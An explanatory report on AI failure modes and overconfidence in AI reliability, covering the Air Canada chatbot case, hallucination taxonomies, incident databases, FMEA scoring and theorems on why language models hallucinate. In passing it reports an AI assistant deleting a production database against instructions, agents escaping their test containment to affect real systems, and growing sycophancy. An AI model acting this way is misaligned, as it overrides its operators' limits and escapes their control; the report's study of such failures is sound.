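# AI failure modes and overconfidence in AI reliability

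## What counts as an AI failure

An AI failure mode is a recognisable way in which an AI system fails to do what its makers and users intend, as when a chatbot states a refund rule that does not exist or a driving system fails to register a cyclist. Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from older branches of engineering, where people have long had to decide how far to rely on machines that work nearly all the time. Overconfidence in AI reliability means trusting a system more than its record supports. It can develop because current systems are often right and sound fluent even when they are wrong.

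A small-claims case from British Columbia is a simple first example. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its support chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after the trip. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with that rule. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", then argued that it could not be liable for what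 a chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

### Fault, error, failure and harm

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computing system, divides what everyday speech calls a chatbot's error into a chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the known or presumed cause of an error, an error as the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system, and a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. The last link in the chain is harm, the damage that somebody suffers because of the failure.

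Moffatt's case has an obvious failure, the wrong sentence on the screen, and an obvious harm, the C$650.88. The error was whatever wrong content the system held or assembled before displaying it. Outsiders know very little about the fault. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reported an Air Canada spokesperson's statement that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, although many retellings treat the episode as a generative AI system making something up. The tribunal heard no evidence on the point. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm note, also found the decision unclear on whether the chatbot used AI at all. If it worked from a script, the most likely fault is a line that someone wrote badly or forgot to update.

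The chain from fault to error to failure to harm can be broken at any step, and much of safety engineering consists of breaking it on purpose. A bad line in a script is a dormant fault until a bereaved customer asks a question that triggers it. A program that compared each reply with the airline's policy page could have caught the error before it became a failure, and a customer who followed the link before paying would have seen the failure and suffered no harm. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classifies a malformed tool call from which the agent recovers as an error without a failure, and an unauthorised disclosure of information as a failure however good the final answer is.

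What counts as an AI failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong. The system as a whole, including the technician, has clearly failed, even though no single component appears to have failed on its own.

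*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses these terms in a different order. It follows an international software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which the error comes first, as a human mistake or a wrong state, and the fault is how that error appears in the software. Both schemes define failure, the term that matters most to users, in the same way.

### Programmed and learned systems

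Deciding that a system has failed requires some idea of what it should have done. In a conventional program, a person has written the rules, so an investigator can find the rule that produced a result, compare it with what the programmer intended, and correct it. A learned system gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a mathematical structure with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them step by step until the outputs resemble the examples. The finished system will respond to practically any input, including ones nobody considered, and no document specifies the right response to each.

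Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind most current chatbots, in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can extend almost any passage plausibly, which is a different skill from answering truthfully. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant with further training on sample answers, judgements of which answers are better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this second stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

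Neither stage supplies a specification. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a complete definition of failure for these models an open research problem, because what counts as a failure varies with the application and the people affected. For example, a novelist may want an invented anecdote, but one in a witness statement could do serious harm. Avižienis and colleagues had already recognised a similar problem in ordinary software: a service can comply with its written specification and still fail its users, who may recognise the failure only from its consequences. This is an exception for programmed systems but close to the normal condition for general-purpose models.

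A partial remedy is to specify the task but not the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* specifies the outcome the user wants, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and the budget it may spend. Someone still has to decide how to score a system that stops before finishing the task. Pan and colleagues count abstention (declining to answer or handing the case to a person) as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning lacks support, but a customer who needed an answer may consider it a failure.

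The lack of a rule to inspect is easiest to see in a hallucination, a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a generative model. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching devices logged them out. When they contacted customer support, "Sam" replied that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and there was no such policy (Goldman 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Users reported cancelling their subscriptions. From the customer's side this looks like Moffatt's experience, and a security executive whom Goldman quotes describes both as hallucinations. The repairs would differ, though, because an airline can correct a bad line in a script, while Cursor's makers had no line containing the false policy.

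A statement can also fail by claiming more than its evidence supports. In June 2026 a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that accompany search results. The summaries had tied two publishers to scams through connections that appeared in none of the linked sources (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own speech. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

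Learned systems are also vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. This can happen even if the model doesn't change. For example, a model that learned an airline's fare rules in spring may keep stating the old rules after the airline changes them in autumn, and its excellent test results from spring won't reflect the change.

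### How often and how badly

Measuring how unreliable a system is requires both a count of its failures and its exposure, meaning the number of uses, hours or miles over which they occurred. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with public-road tests of self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Four companies' records contain 479 disengagements, occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. In the Air Canada case, the decision does not record how many bereavement questions the chatbot answered, so its failure rate cannot be estimated from Moffatt's experience.

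Severity is how much harm a failure does, as distinct from how often it happens. Avižienis and colleagues grade it against the benefit of the service when it works. In a minor failure the harm is of similar size to that benefit; in a catastrophic one it is larger by orders of magnitude, or beyond comparison. A common first measure of risk then multiplies the two quantities:

risk = probability of a failure × average severity when one occurs

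Some invented figures show how little average accuracy reveals about this product.

| System | Cases it gets wrong | Cost of an error | Errors in a million uses | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $1 | 10,000 | $0.01 |
| B | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | 100 | $100 |
| C | 1% | $1 for 99 errors in 100, $1,000,000 for the other | 10,000 | $100.01 |

System B makes a hundredth as many errors as System A, but its expected loss is ten thousand times larger. By this measure, B would be safer only if its average error cost less than a hundred times as much as A's. System C is more troubling because its accuracy is 99%, the same as A's. If its developers removed every harmless error, its accuracy would rise from 99% to 99.99%, but its expected loss would fall by less than one cent per use.

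Real systems can resemble C. The severity of AI agents' failures is heavy-tailed, according to Pan and colleagues, which means that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an accuracy score counts a formatting slip the same as the deletion of files. They mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise score respectably. Aviation regulators instead use targets that specify both severity and exposure, such as the US target Rabanser and colleagues cite of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

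Multiplying probability by consequence also has a weakness, because the resulting single number equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Kaplan and Garrick raised this objection in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They found the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading and defined risk instead as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and damage. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless credit the product to them.

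An AI system that errs in 1% of cases at $10,000 per error has the same expected loss, $100 per use, as one that errs in 0.01% of cases at $1,000,000 per error. Over a thousand uses, the first will cost its owner about $100,000, which the owner can budget for. The second will most likely cost nothing, but there is about a one in ten chance that it will cost $1,000,000 or more. A large insurer might be indifferent between the two systems, but a small clinic should not be. Expected loss works reasonably well as a measure when losses recur and somebody can absorb them, but it is misleading when a single loss would be ruinous.

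Kaplan and Garrick also responded to the complaint that nuclear risk studies miss the scenarios to fear, which are the ones nobody has listed. They proposed adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened yet. No one has examined how a learned system responds to most possible inputs, so the probability of this category is hard to estimate and hard to dismiss as negligible.

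### Two kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence has two meanings in this report. The first is a model expressing more certainty in its answers than their accuracy warrants. The standard for judging this is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A model that states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time is overconfident.

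People are overconfident in a model when they rely on it more than its record and the stakes justify. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and add that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. They suggest judging trust by how little provision someone has made for the other party's failures. By that measure, a company that removes its human reviewers shows that it trusts the software, even if its managers say otherwise.

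Either kind can occur without the other. A lawyer who looks up every citation from an overconfident model loses time but doesn't trust the model too much. In the opposite case, a model reports 99% confidence and is right exactly 99% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its owner takes 99% to mean "safe" and lets it act alone on decisions where one mistake costs a million dollars, for an expected loss of $10,000 per decision. Calibration measures how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and doesn't account for the cost of a wrong answer.

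The two do reinforce each other. Rabanser and colleagues note that poor calibration leads users to trust a system too much or to defer needlessly to someone else. But people can over-rely on a system that expresses no confidence, and the person who over-relies on it may not be the one using it. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal found the customer's reliance reasonable because nothing indicated that one part of the website was less accurate than another. It instead criticized Air Canada for not taking reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. It is less clear whether customers who knew they were talking to an AI could claim that their reliance was reasonable. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, asked in an interview with National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on such advice "when you know they can be unreliable".

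## How AI failures are classified

A linguist could classify the false refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt as a statement that contradicts the airline's policy page. An engineer could classify the same failure by the part of the system that produced it, and an insurer by the money Moffatt lost. Researchers have developed schemes of all three kinds, and a scheme that suits one purpose can be of little use for another.

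### Sorting by content

False or unsupported text is usually sorted into two types, following research on automatic summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC news articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four by AI systems and one by a journalist. Three annotators read every summary and marked whatever the article did not support.

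One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because it wrongly combined a name and an office from the article. Another system changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, which appears nowhere in the article, so that error is extrinsic.

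By these definitions, a hallucination can be true. One system and the journalist's own summary both dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. More than 70% of the summaries contained some kind of hallucination, though the systems tested are now very old.

Whether a statement matches its source and whether it is true are separate questions. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) use "faithfulness" for consistency with the source and "factuality" for agreement with facts about the world. In one of their examples, the source text states that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the source. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, the source neither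 confirms nor refutes the claim. A summary can also be faithful but false if its source is mistaken.

These categories work well when the system is given a source document, because a person or a program can compare the output with it. They are harder to apply to a chatbot that answers from what it learned in training. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, proposes treating the training data as the source. It keeps "intrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the user's input, and redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data.

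Their examples show how far this departs from everyday usage. In one, a user asks in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination. In another, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is a model praising the book collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

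The distinction helps in choosing a fix. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure could stop it from inventing bookshops, but would not teach it who hosted the Olympics, while giving it a search tool might. The distinction is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by asking about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most advanced models have seen, and about things the researchers made up. For most other answers, outsiders can check truth far more easily than support in the training data.

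A widely cited 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues uses a different scheme, which Bang and colleagues criticise. It divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, which contradict or invent facts about the world, and failures of faithfulness, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the answer's own logic. Under this scheme, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination after all. But the two categories overlap. If a patient's record correctly gives a dose of 5 mg and the summary gives 50 mg, the summary is both unfaithful and false. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* adds that a factuality hallucination may be intrinsic or extrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) attributes the overlap to confusing the source of an error with the standard for judging it.

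Researchers define the same terms differently. *The Map of Misbelief* calls it an "extrinsic" hallucination when a model gets wrong a fact that its training data covered. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) reserves "intrinsic" for a mismatch between what a model has learned and the facts, which seems to describe the same mistake.

"Hallucination" is now used for most language model errors, and occasionally for accurate output. Ji and colleagues include cases in which a model reproduces real email addresses and phone numbers from its training data, because the source text did not contain them. Those details are accurate, and the harm is to privacy. Anyone comparing two hallucination rates therefore needs to know what each set of testers counted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks and pairs a test of intrinsic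 hallucination with three extrinsic ones from HalluLens. The broad sense of the word is good enough for a user deciding whether to rely on an answer, but an engineer deciding what to fix needs narrower categories.

### Sorting by place in the system

Labels for text are also of limited help with systems that act, because an agent that deletes the wrong database may describe what it did truthfully. Pan and colleagues instead sort failures into four levels by where in the system they arise. A hypothetical agent that handles airline refunds could fail at any of these levels.

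| Level | How the refund agent might fail | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Component | It retrieves last year's fare rule and presents it as current | A check on the source and its date |
| 2. Operational loop | A payment request times out, and the agent repeats it until the customer has four refunds | A limit on retries and a way to reverse payments |
| 3. Agent conduct | It pays a sum that only a manager may approve | A permission check that the agent cannot bypass |
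| 4. Network or governance | A second agent, running on the same model, reviews the refund and makes the same mistake | Review by an independent system or a person |

In an operational-loop failure, the agent chooses the wrong tool, skips a check or does not stop when it should. In a conduct failure, it does something it has no authority to do, which can happen even if every step of the loop runs properly, so Pan and colleagues want a separate mechanism to enforce the agent's permissions. They suggest specifying its work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like an untrusted account's.

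This scheme is good for assigning repairs, since different people usually look after the model, the software around it, the permissions and the organisation's procedures. It is less suitable for counting failures, because a serious incident can involve several levels and could be counted once or once for each level. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which AI agents got out of the closed environment meant to contain them. They place the discovery of a network route out at Level 1, the agent's decision to continue past the boundary at Level 2, its unauthorised effects on real systems at Level 3, and the weak oversight of the test at Level 4.

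The choice of level can also affect who gets the blame. Deloitte Australia prepared a report for the government that contained apparent AI-generated errors, including nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Pan and colleagues classify this, like the Air Canada chatbot case, as mainly a Level 1 failure. That makes sense to whoever maintains the model, but a more useful description for Deloitte is that its staff delivered the report without catching the invented references, which would be a problem whichever model had written them. Pan and colleagues recognise that human and organisational conditions influence whether anyone catches a technical failure, but none of their four levels obviously covers a consultant's failure to check.

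### Sorting by recorded harm

Another approach is to collect failures that have already happened. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that debates about AI policy tended to assume that the products worked, when many did not do what their sellers claimed. They reviewed 283 public incidents and produced a taxonomy of the ways AI systems fail to function. It includes attempts at tasks that no system could perform, such as telling from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal.

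Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, started from that taxonomy. They searched two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and selected by hand the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, then coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people who suffered them, and every failure mode that contributed.

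Raji and colleagues had focused on engineering failures, but many of the new incidents had more to do with how people used the system. Li and colleagues therefore added failure modes that cover use, and their final list has 14 failure modes in four categories.

| Category | Incidents | Share of the 499 | Most frequent failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56) |
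| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can belong to several categories. For example, when AI-generated falsehoods reached a court, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination by the model and improper use by the person who had not verified its output, because the harm required both. Those two labels together would also describe Deloitte's report better than a technical label alone.

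Li and colleagues define failure modes more broadly than engineers do, including the ways in which users and social structures cause harm. Malicious use contributed to about 40% of their incidents and hallucination to about 11%. A deepfake that imitates an executive well enough to obtain a payment causes harm, but the system has not failed in the engineering sense, because it did what the fraudster wanted. The percentages show what kinds of harm people report, and are a poor guide to how often AI systems malfunction.

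They also found that most incidents harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. When the people harmed had interacted with it, the most common failure mode was hallucination. A company that tests only whether its model gives customers accurate answers will miss most of the harms in this collection.

The collections don't record how much each AI system was used, so none of these counts is a rate. Ranking systems by them would be as misleading as ranking self-driving cars by total disengagements without accounting for miles driven.

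Reporting is also uneven. Li and colleagues expect sensational events such as deepfake impersonations to be overrepresented, and faults that developers find during testing to be underrepresented. Harms that build up slowly rarely enter a database that defines an incident as a single event. When a report did not establish whether anyone had actually been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. The totals also don't reflect severity, since each of the five incidents involving loss of life counts the same as each of the 108 involving impersonation or identity theft.

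A bigger collection would not solve these problems. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) assembles 9,705 entries from three repositories, each represented by one media article. It classifies what organisations and others reportedly did after an incident, such as restricting a product, going to court or denying responsibility. These categories could help a company plan its response, but the numbers still reflect what journalists chose to cover.

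Calculating a failure rate requires counting successes as well as failures. Popchanovska and colleagues cite research in which general-purpose language models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their responses to verifiable questions about US federal court cases. Those percentages take correct responses into account, but they apply only to the models the researchers tested.

### Weaknesses that fade

Test results of this kind can go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2 November 2026), Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect in successively newer models. They called a finding expired if, by September 2026, the trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect.

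By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. The expired weaknesses include miscounting the letters in a word, overlooking facts in the middle of a long document, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and inventing citations. In a 2023 study, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that they rarely made anything up. In a blog post about the results (*The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, 2026), Stephen Turner puts the fabrication rate of the best current models at or near zero.

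The three effects that grew are an AI judge's preference for its own output, praise that follows the user's preference, and a bias towards certain numbers when a model picks one at random. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, but press coverage overstated the flattery. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), reported it as a general trend. Gubailovsky also gives the average lifetime of an expired finding as about 16 months, with a wide spread. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described the problem, while a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

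There are two reasons not to read the study as a forecast that AI failures will resolve themselves. First, Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers have an incentive to fix well-known weaknesses, so obscure ones may last longer. Second, a failure classified as expired can still occur. Under their rule, a model's invented references could fall from 55% to 11% and the failure would count as expired, and an effect can expire overall while remaining strong in individual models. The failures that had weakened but not expired include hallucinations in niche subjects, invented names of software packages, and vulnerability to instructions that an attacker hides in a document.

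Categories of AI failure stay useful longer than measurements of how often each failure occurs. A fabricated reference is the same kind of error in 2026 as in 2023, but an error rate from 2023 is almost useless for judging a current model. Delays in academic publishing make this worse. Turner points to an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

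### Scoring failures in advance

A hospital or an airline cannot wait for incidents to accumulate before deciding what to guard against. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a long-established method in safety engineering, is a way of working this out beforehand. A team lists what the system is supposed to do, then the ways in which each function can go wrong, and then the causes and effects of each failure. In the traditional version it also gives every failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, for occurrence, and for detection. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The product of the scores determines which problem the team deals with first:

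risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Consider software that condenses a patient's hospital records into a page for the next doctor. The scores here are invented.

| Failure mode | Possible effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong date for a follow-up appointment | A wasted journey | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |
| Leaves out a severe penicillin allergy | A fatal reaction | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
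| Adds a diagnosis that is not in the records | Unnecessary treatment | 7 | 3 | 5 | 105 |

The exercise reveals a failure that the hallucination schemes would not cover. The wrong date is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the records, and the added diagnosis is an extrinsic one. The missing allergy is neither, because a summary can omit it even when every sentence is true and well supported. A team that starts from the software's functions, one of which is to warn doctors about allergies, is much more likely to find it.

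The ranking, however, is flawed, because it puts a wasted journey ahead of a possible death. The error comes from multiplying ordinal scores, which put things in order without measuring the distances between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. The team could just as well have labelled its worst class of harm 20. The order of severity would stay the same, but the product for the allergy would double to 240, moving it to the top of the list.

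The quantities behind the scores can differ far more than the scores do. Suppose wrong dates have an occurrence score of 7, meaning they appear in one summary in 100, and missing allergies have a score of 2, meaning one in 100,000. Suppose also that staff miss half of each kind of error. If an unnoticed wrong date costs $100 on average and an unnoticed missing allergy costs $1,000,000, the expected losses are $0.50 and $5 per summary. The missing allergy is therefore ten times as large a risk, even though its scores have a lower product.

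In an FMEA table with 300 rows, a catastrophic failure with a low occurrence score can rank so low that the team runs out of time or money before reaching it. Defenders of FMEA can reply that the risk priority number is only a prompt for discussion and that no sensible team would put an appointment before an allergy, which is probably true when the table has three rows. A simple safeguard is to check severity first and require action on any failure that could kill a patient, whatever its risk priority number.

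The occurrence score for a learned system is also largely a guess until someone has tested the exact version in use, and the team has to revisit it whenever the developer updates the model. The severity score is more stable because it depends on what the hospital does with the summary. FMEA also covers only the failures that somebody thought to list, which leaves Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category unscored.

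Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by listing causes, warning signs and controls for each failure mode instead of scores. For hallucination, the warning signs include missing citations and contradictions with the sources, and one control is to check where each statement came from. In the hospital, that check should catch the added diagnosis. It would not catch the missing allergy, because there is no statement to trace. To catch that, the hospital needs to check that each allergy in the patient's records appears in the summary.

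## Why models trained on text produce false statements

A chatbot that answers from what it learned in training may give an answer even if the training text never contained one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

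Researchers have tried to explain such false answers with theorems about what any system can learn from text, whatever its internal design. The most informative of these concern base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not post-trained.

### Facts without a pattern

A model can infer some facts from rules. If it has learned how numbers work, it can state correctly that 17 is less than 252,395, even if nobody has ever written that down. Other facts, such as people's birthdays and what most people eat for lunch, follow no such rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls these facts arbitrary and gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can't work out whether that sentence is true from text about other people's lunches.

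Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a good predictor should give some probability to sentences that are plausible but false. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working correctly, even if the user ate something else. When the same probabilities are used to write sentences, the output includes plausible statements about things that never happened.

How often this happens depends on the missing mass, which is the share of true statements that never appeared in the training data, with each statement weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data by the total number of statements. An invented corpus of 20 birthday statements shows how the estimate works.

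| Person | Times the birthday appears |
|---|---|
| Ada | 6 |
| Boris | 5 |
| Chen | 3 |
| Dalia | 2 |
| Emeka, Farah, Goran and Hana | 1 each |

Four of the 20 statements are the only mention of someone's birthday, so the estimated chance that the next birthday statement will be about somebody new is 4/20, or 20%. This is reasonable because if one of the 20 statements were removed at random, there would be a 4 in 20 chance that the other 19 didn't contain the same fact.

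Kalai and Vempala then assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability have an average frequency in real text equal to that probability. This is unrelated to the confidence the model reports to users. If 20% of real birthday statements are about people outside the corpus, about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will be about such people too. The model has no information about their birthdays, and only one date in 365 is right, ignoring leap years, so about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false.

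A model could avoid this by repeating only the birthdays in its corpus. It would then never write a false one, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would produce familiar birthdays 100% of the time when they make up only 80% of real text. Kalai and Vempala's bound includes this escape route. For at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

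The monofact rate is the Good-Turing estimate, and n is the number of training documents. For the model that only repeats, the monofact rate and the miscalibration are both 20%, so they cancel out. The last two terms allow for chance, because an invented statement may happen to be true and the Good-Turing estimate may be inaccurate.

These allowances can reduce the bound to zero or below. In the invented corpus n is only 20, so the last term is greater than 1. Even with a larger corpus, the bound for birthdays would be below zero, because there are only 364 false dates for each true one, and 300/364 is 82%, far more than the 20% it is subtracted from. The bound works much better for lunches, since the possible combinations of person, food, place and time vastly outnumber the meals people actually ate.

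Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and no user supplies a misleading prompt. The most important assumption is that the training data don't help a model tell true unseen statements from false ones. This doesn't hold for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit. Kalai and Vempala generally expect more hallucination under real conditions than under these ideal ones, but they accept that some features of real text, such as documents with several facts, might lower the minimum rate.

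They also show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate from the same assumptions. To demonstrate this, they use a crude algorithm that memorises the facts in its corpus and spreads a probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over unseen statements. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

References to books and articles recur in bibliographies, indexes and authors' CVs, so few of them appear only once, and the theory predicts no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models in 2023 invented them anyway, which Kalai and Vempala tentatively attribute to other causes, such as limited capacity. Queen and Zou measured a later decline in fabricated citations, which fits the prediction, although the wider use of search tools might also explain it.

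### Writing compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended this work by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that writes only valid statements must, in some sense, be able to tell the two apart. If that is impossible for some kind of fact, the model must also make errors when it writes about facts of that kind.

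They call the second task Is-It-Valid. It works like an exam in which half the statements come from real text, all of it valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this exam without further training. It marks a statement "valid" if it would generate that statement with a probability above a threshold, and "error" otherwise. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors, which is the probability each error would have if a model generated nothing but errors, all equally often. Kalai and colleagues prove that

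err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in the sets V and E. Suppose the invented corpus comes from a town of 108 people. It mentions eight of them, and the other 100 account for exactly 20% of future birthday statements. The model generates one of the eight birthdays in the corpus 80% of the time. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 36,500 possible pairings of an unmentioned person with a date.

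| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the town |
|---|---|---|
| V | The valid statements | 108 |
| E | The plausible errors | 39,312 (364 wrong dates per person) |
| err_iiv | The share of the exam that the model gets wrong | 10% |
| δ | The difference between how often the model and real text produce statements above the threshold | 0 |
| err | The probability that the model generates an error | 19.9% |

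The threshold is 1/39,312, or about 0.0025%. Every birthday in the corpus has a probability far above the threshold, and each guess about an unseen person, at roughly 0.0005%, falls below it. The model therefore rejects every statement about the 100 unseen people. It is right about all the false statements but wrong about 20% of the real ones. Since real statements are half of the exam, the model gets 10% of the exam wrong. The bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%, just under the model's true error rate.

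The proof treats the two kinds of exam mistake separately. One is accepting an error. Each error has weight 1/(2|E|) in the exam, and the model accepts it only if it would generate it with probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice its exam weight to the generation error.

The other mistake on the exam is to reject a valid statement. Twice the exam weight of these mistakes equals the share of real text below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold differs from this by at most δ. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold is errors. Adding these to the errors above the threshold gives the bound.

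The theorem would matter little if δ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. If a model produced statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, training could still easily improve its predictions by multiplying the probabilities of all those statements by one constant. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. That evidence is indirect, because it comes from multiple-choice questions and the theorem is about free generation.

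The 2025 paper also covers prompts and training data that include "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, it replaces the monofact rate with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. This version does work for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and δ at zero, a base model will almost certainly be wrong at least 18% of the time. Outsiders can rarely calculate the figure for a commercial model because they don't have its training data.

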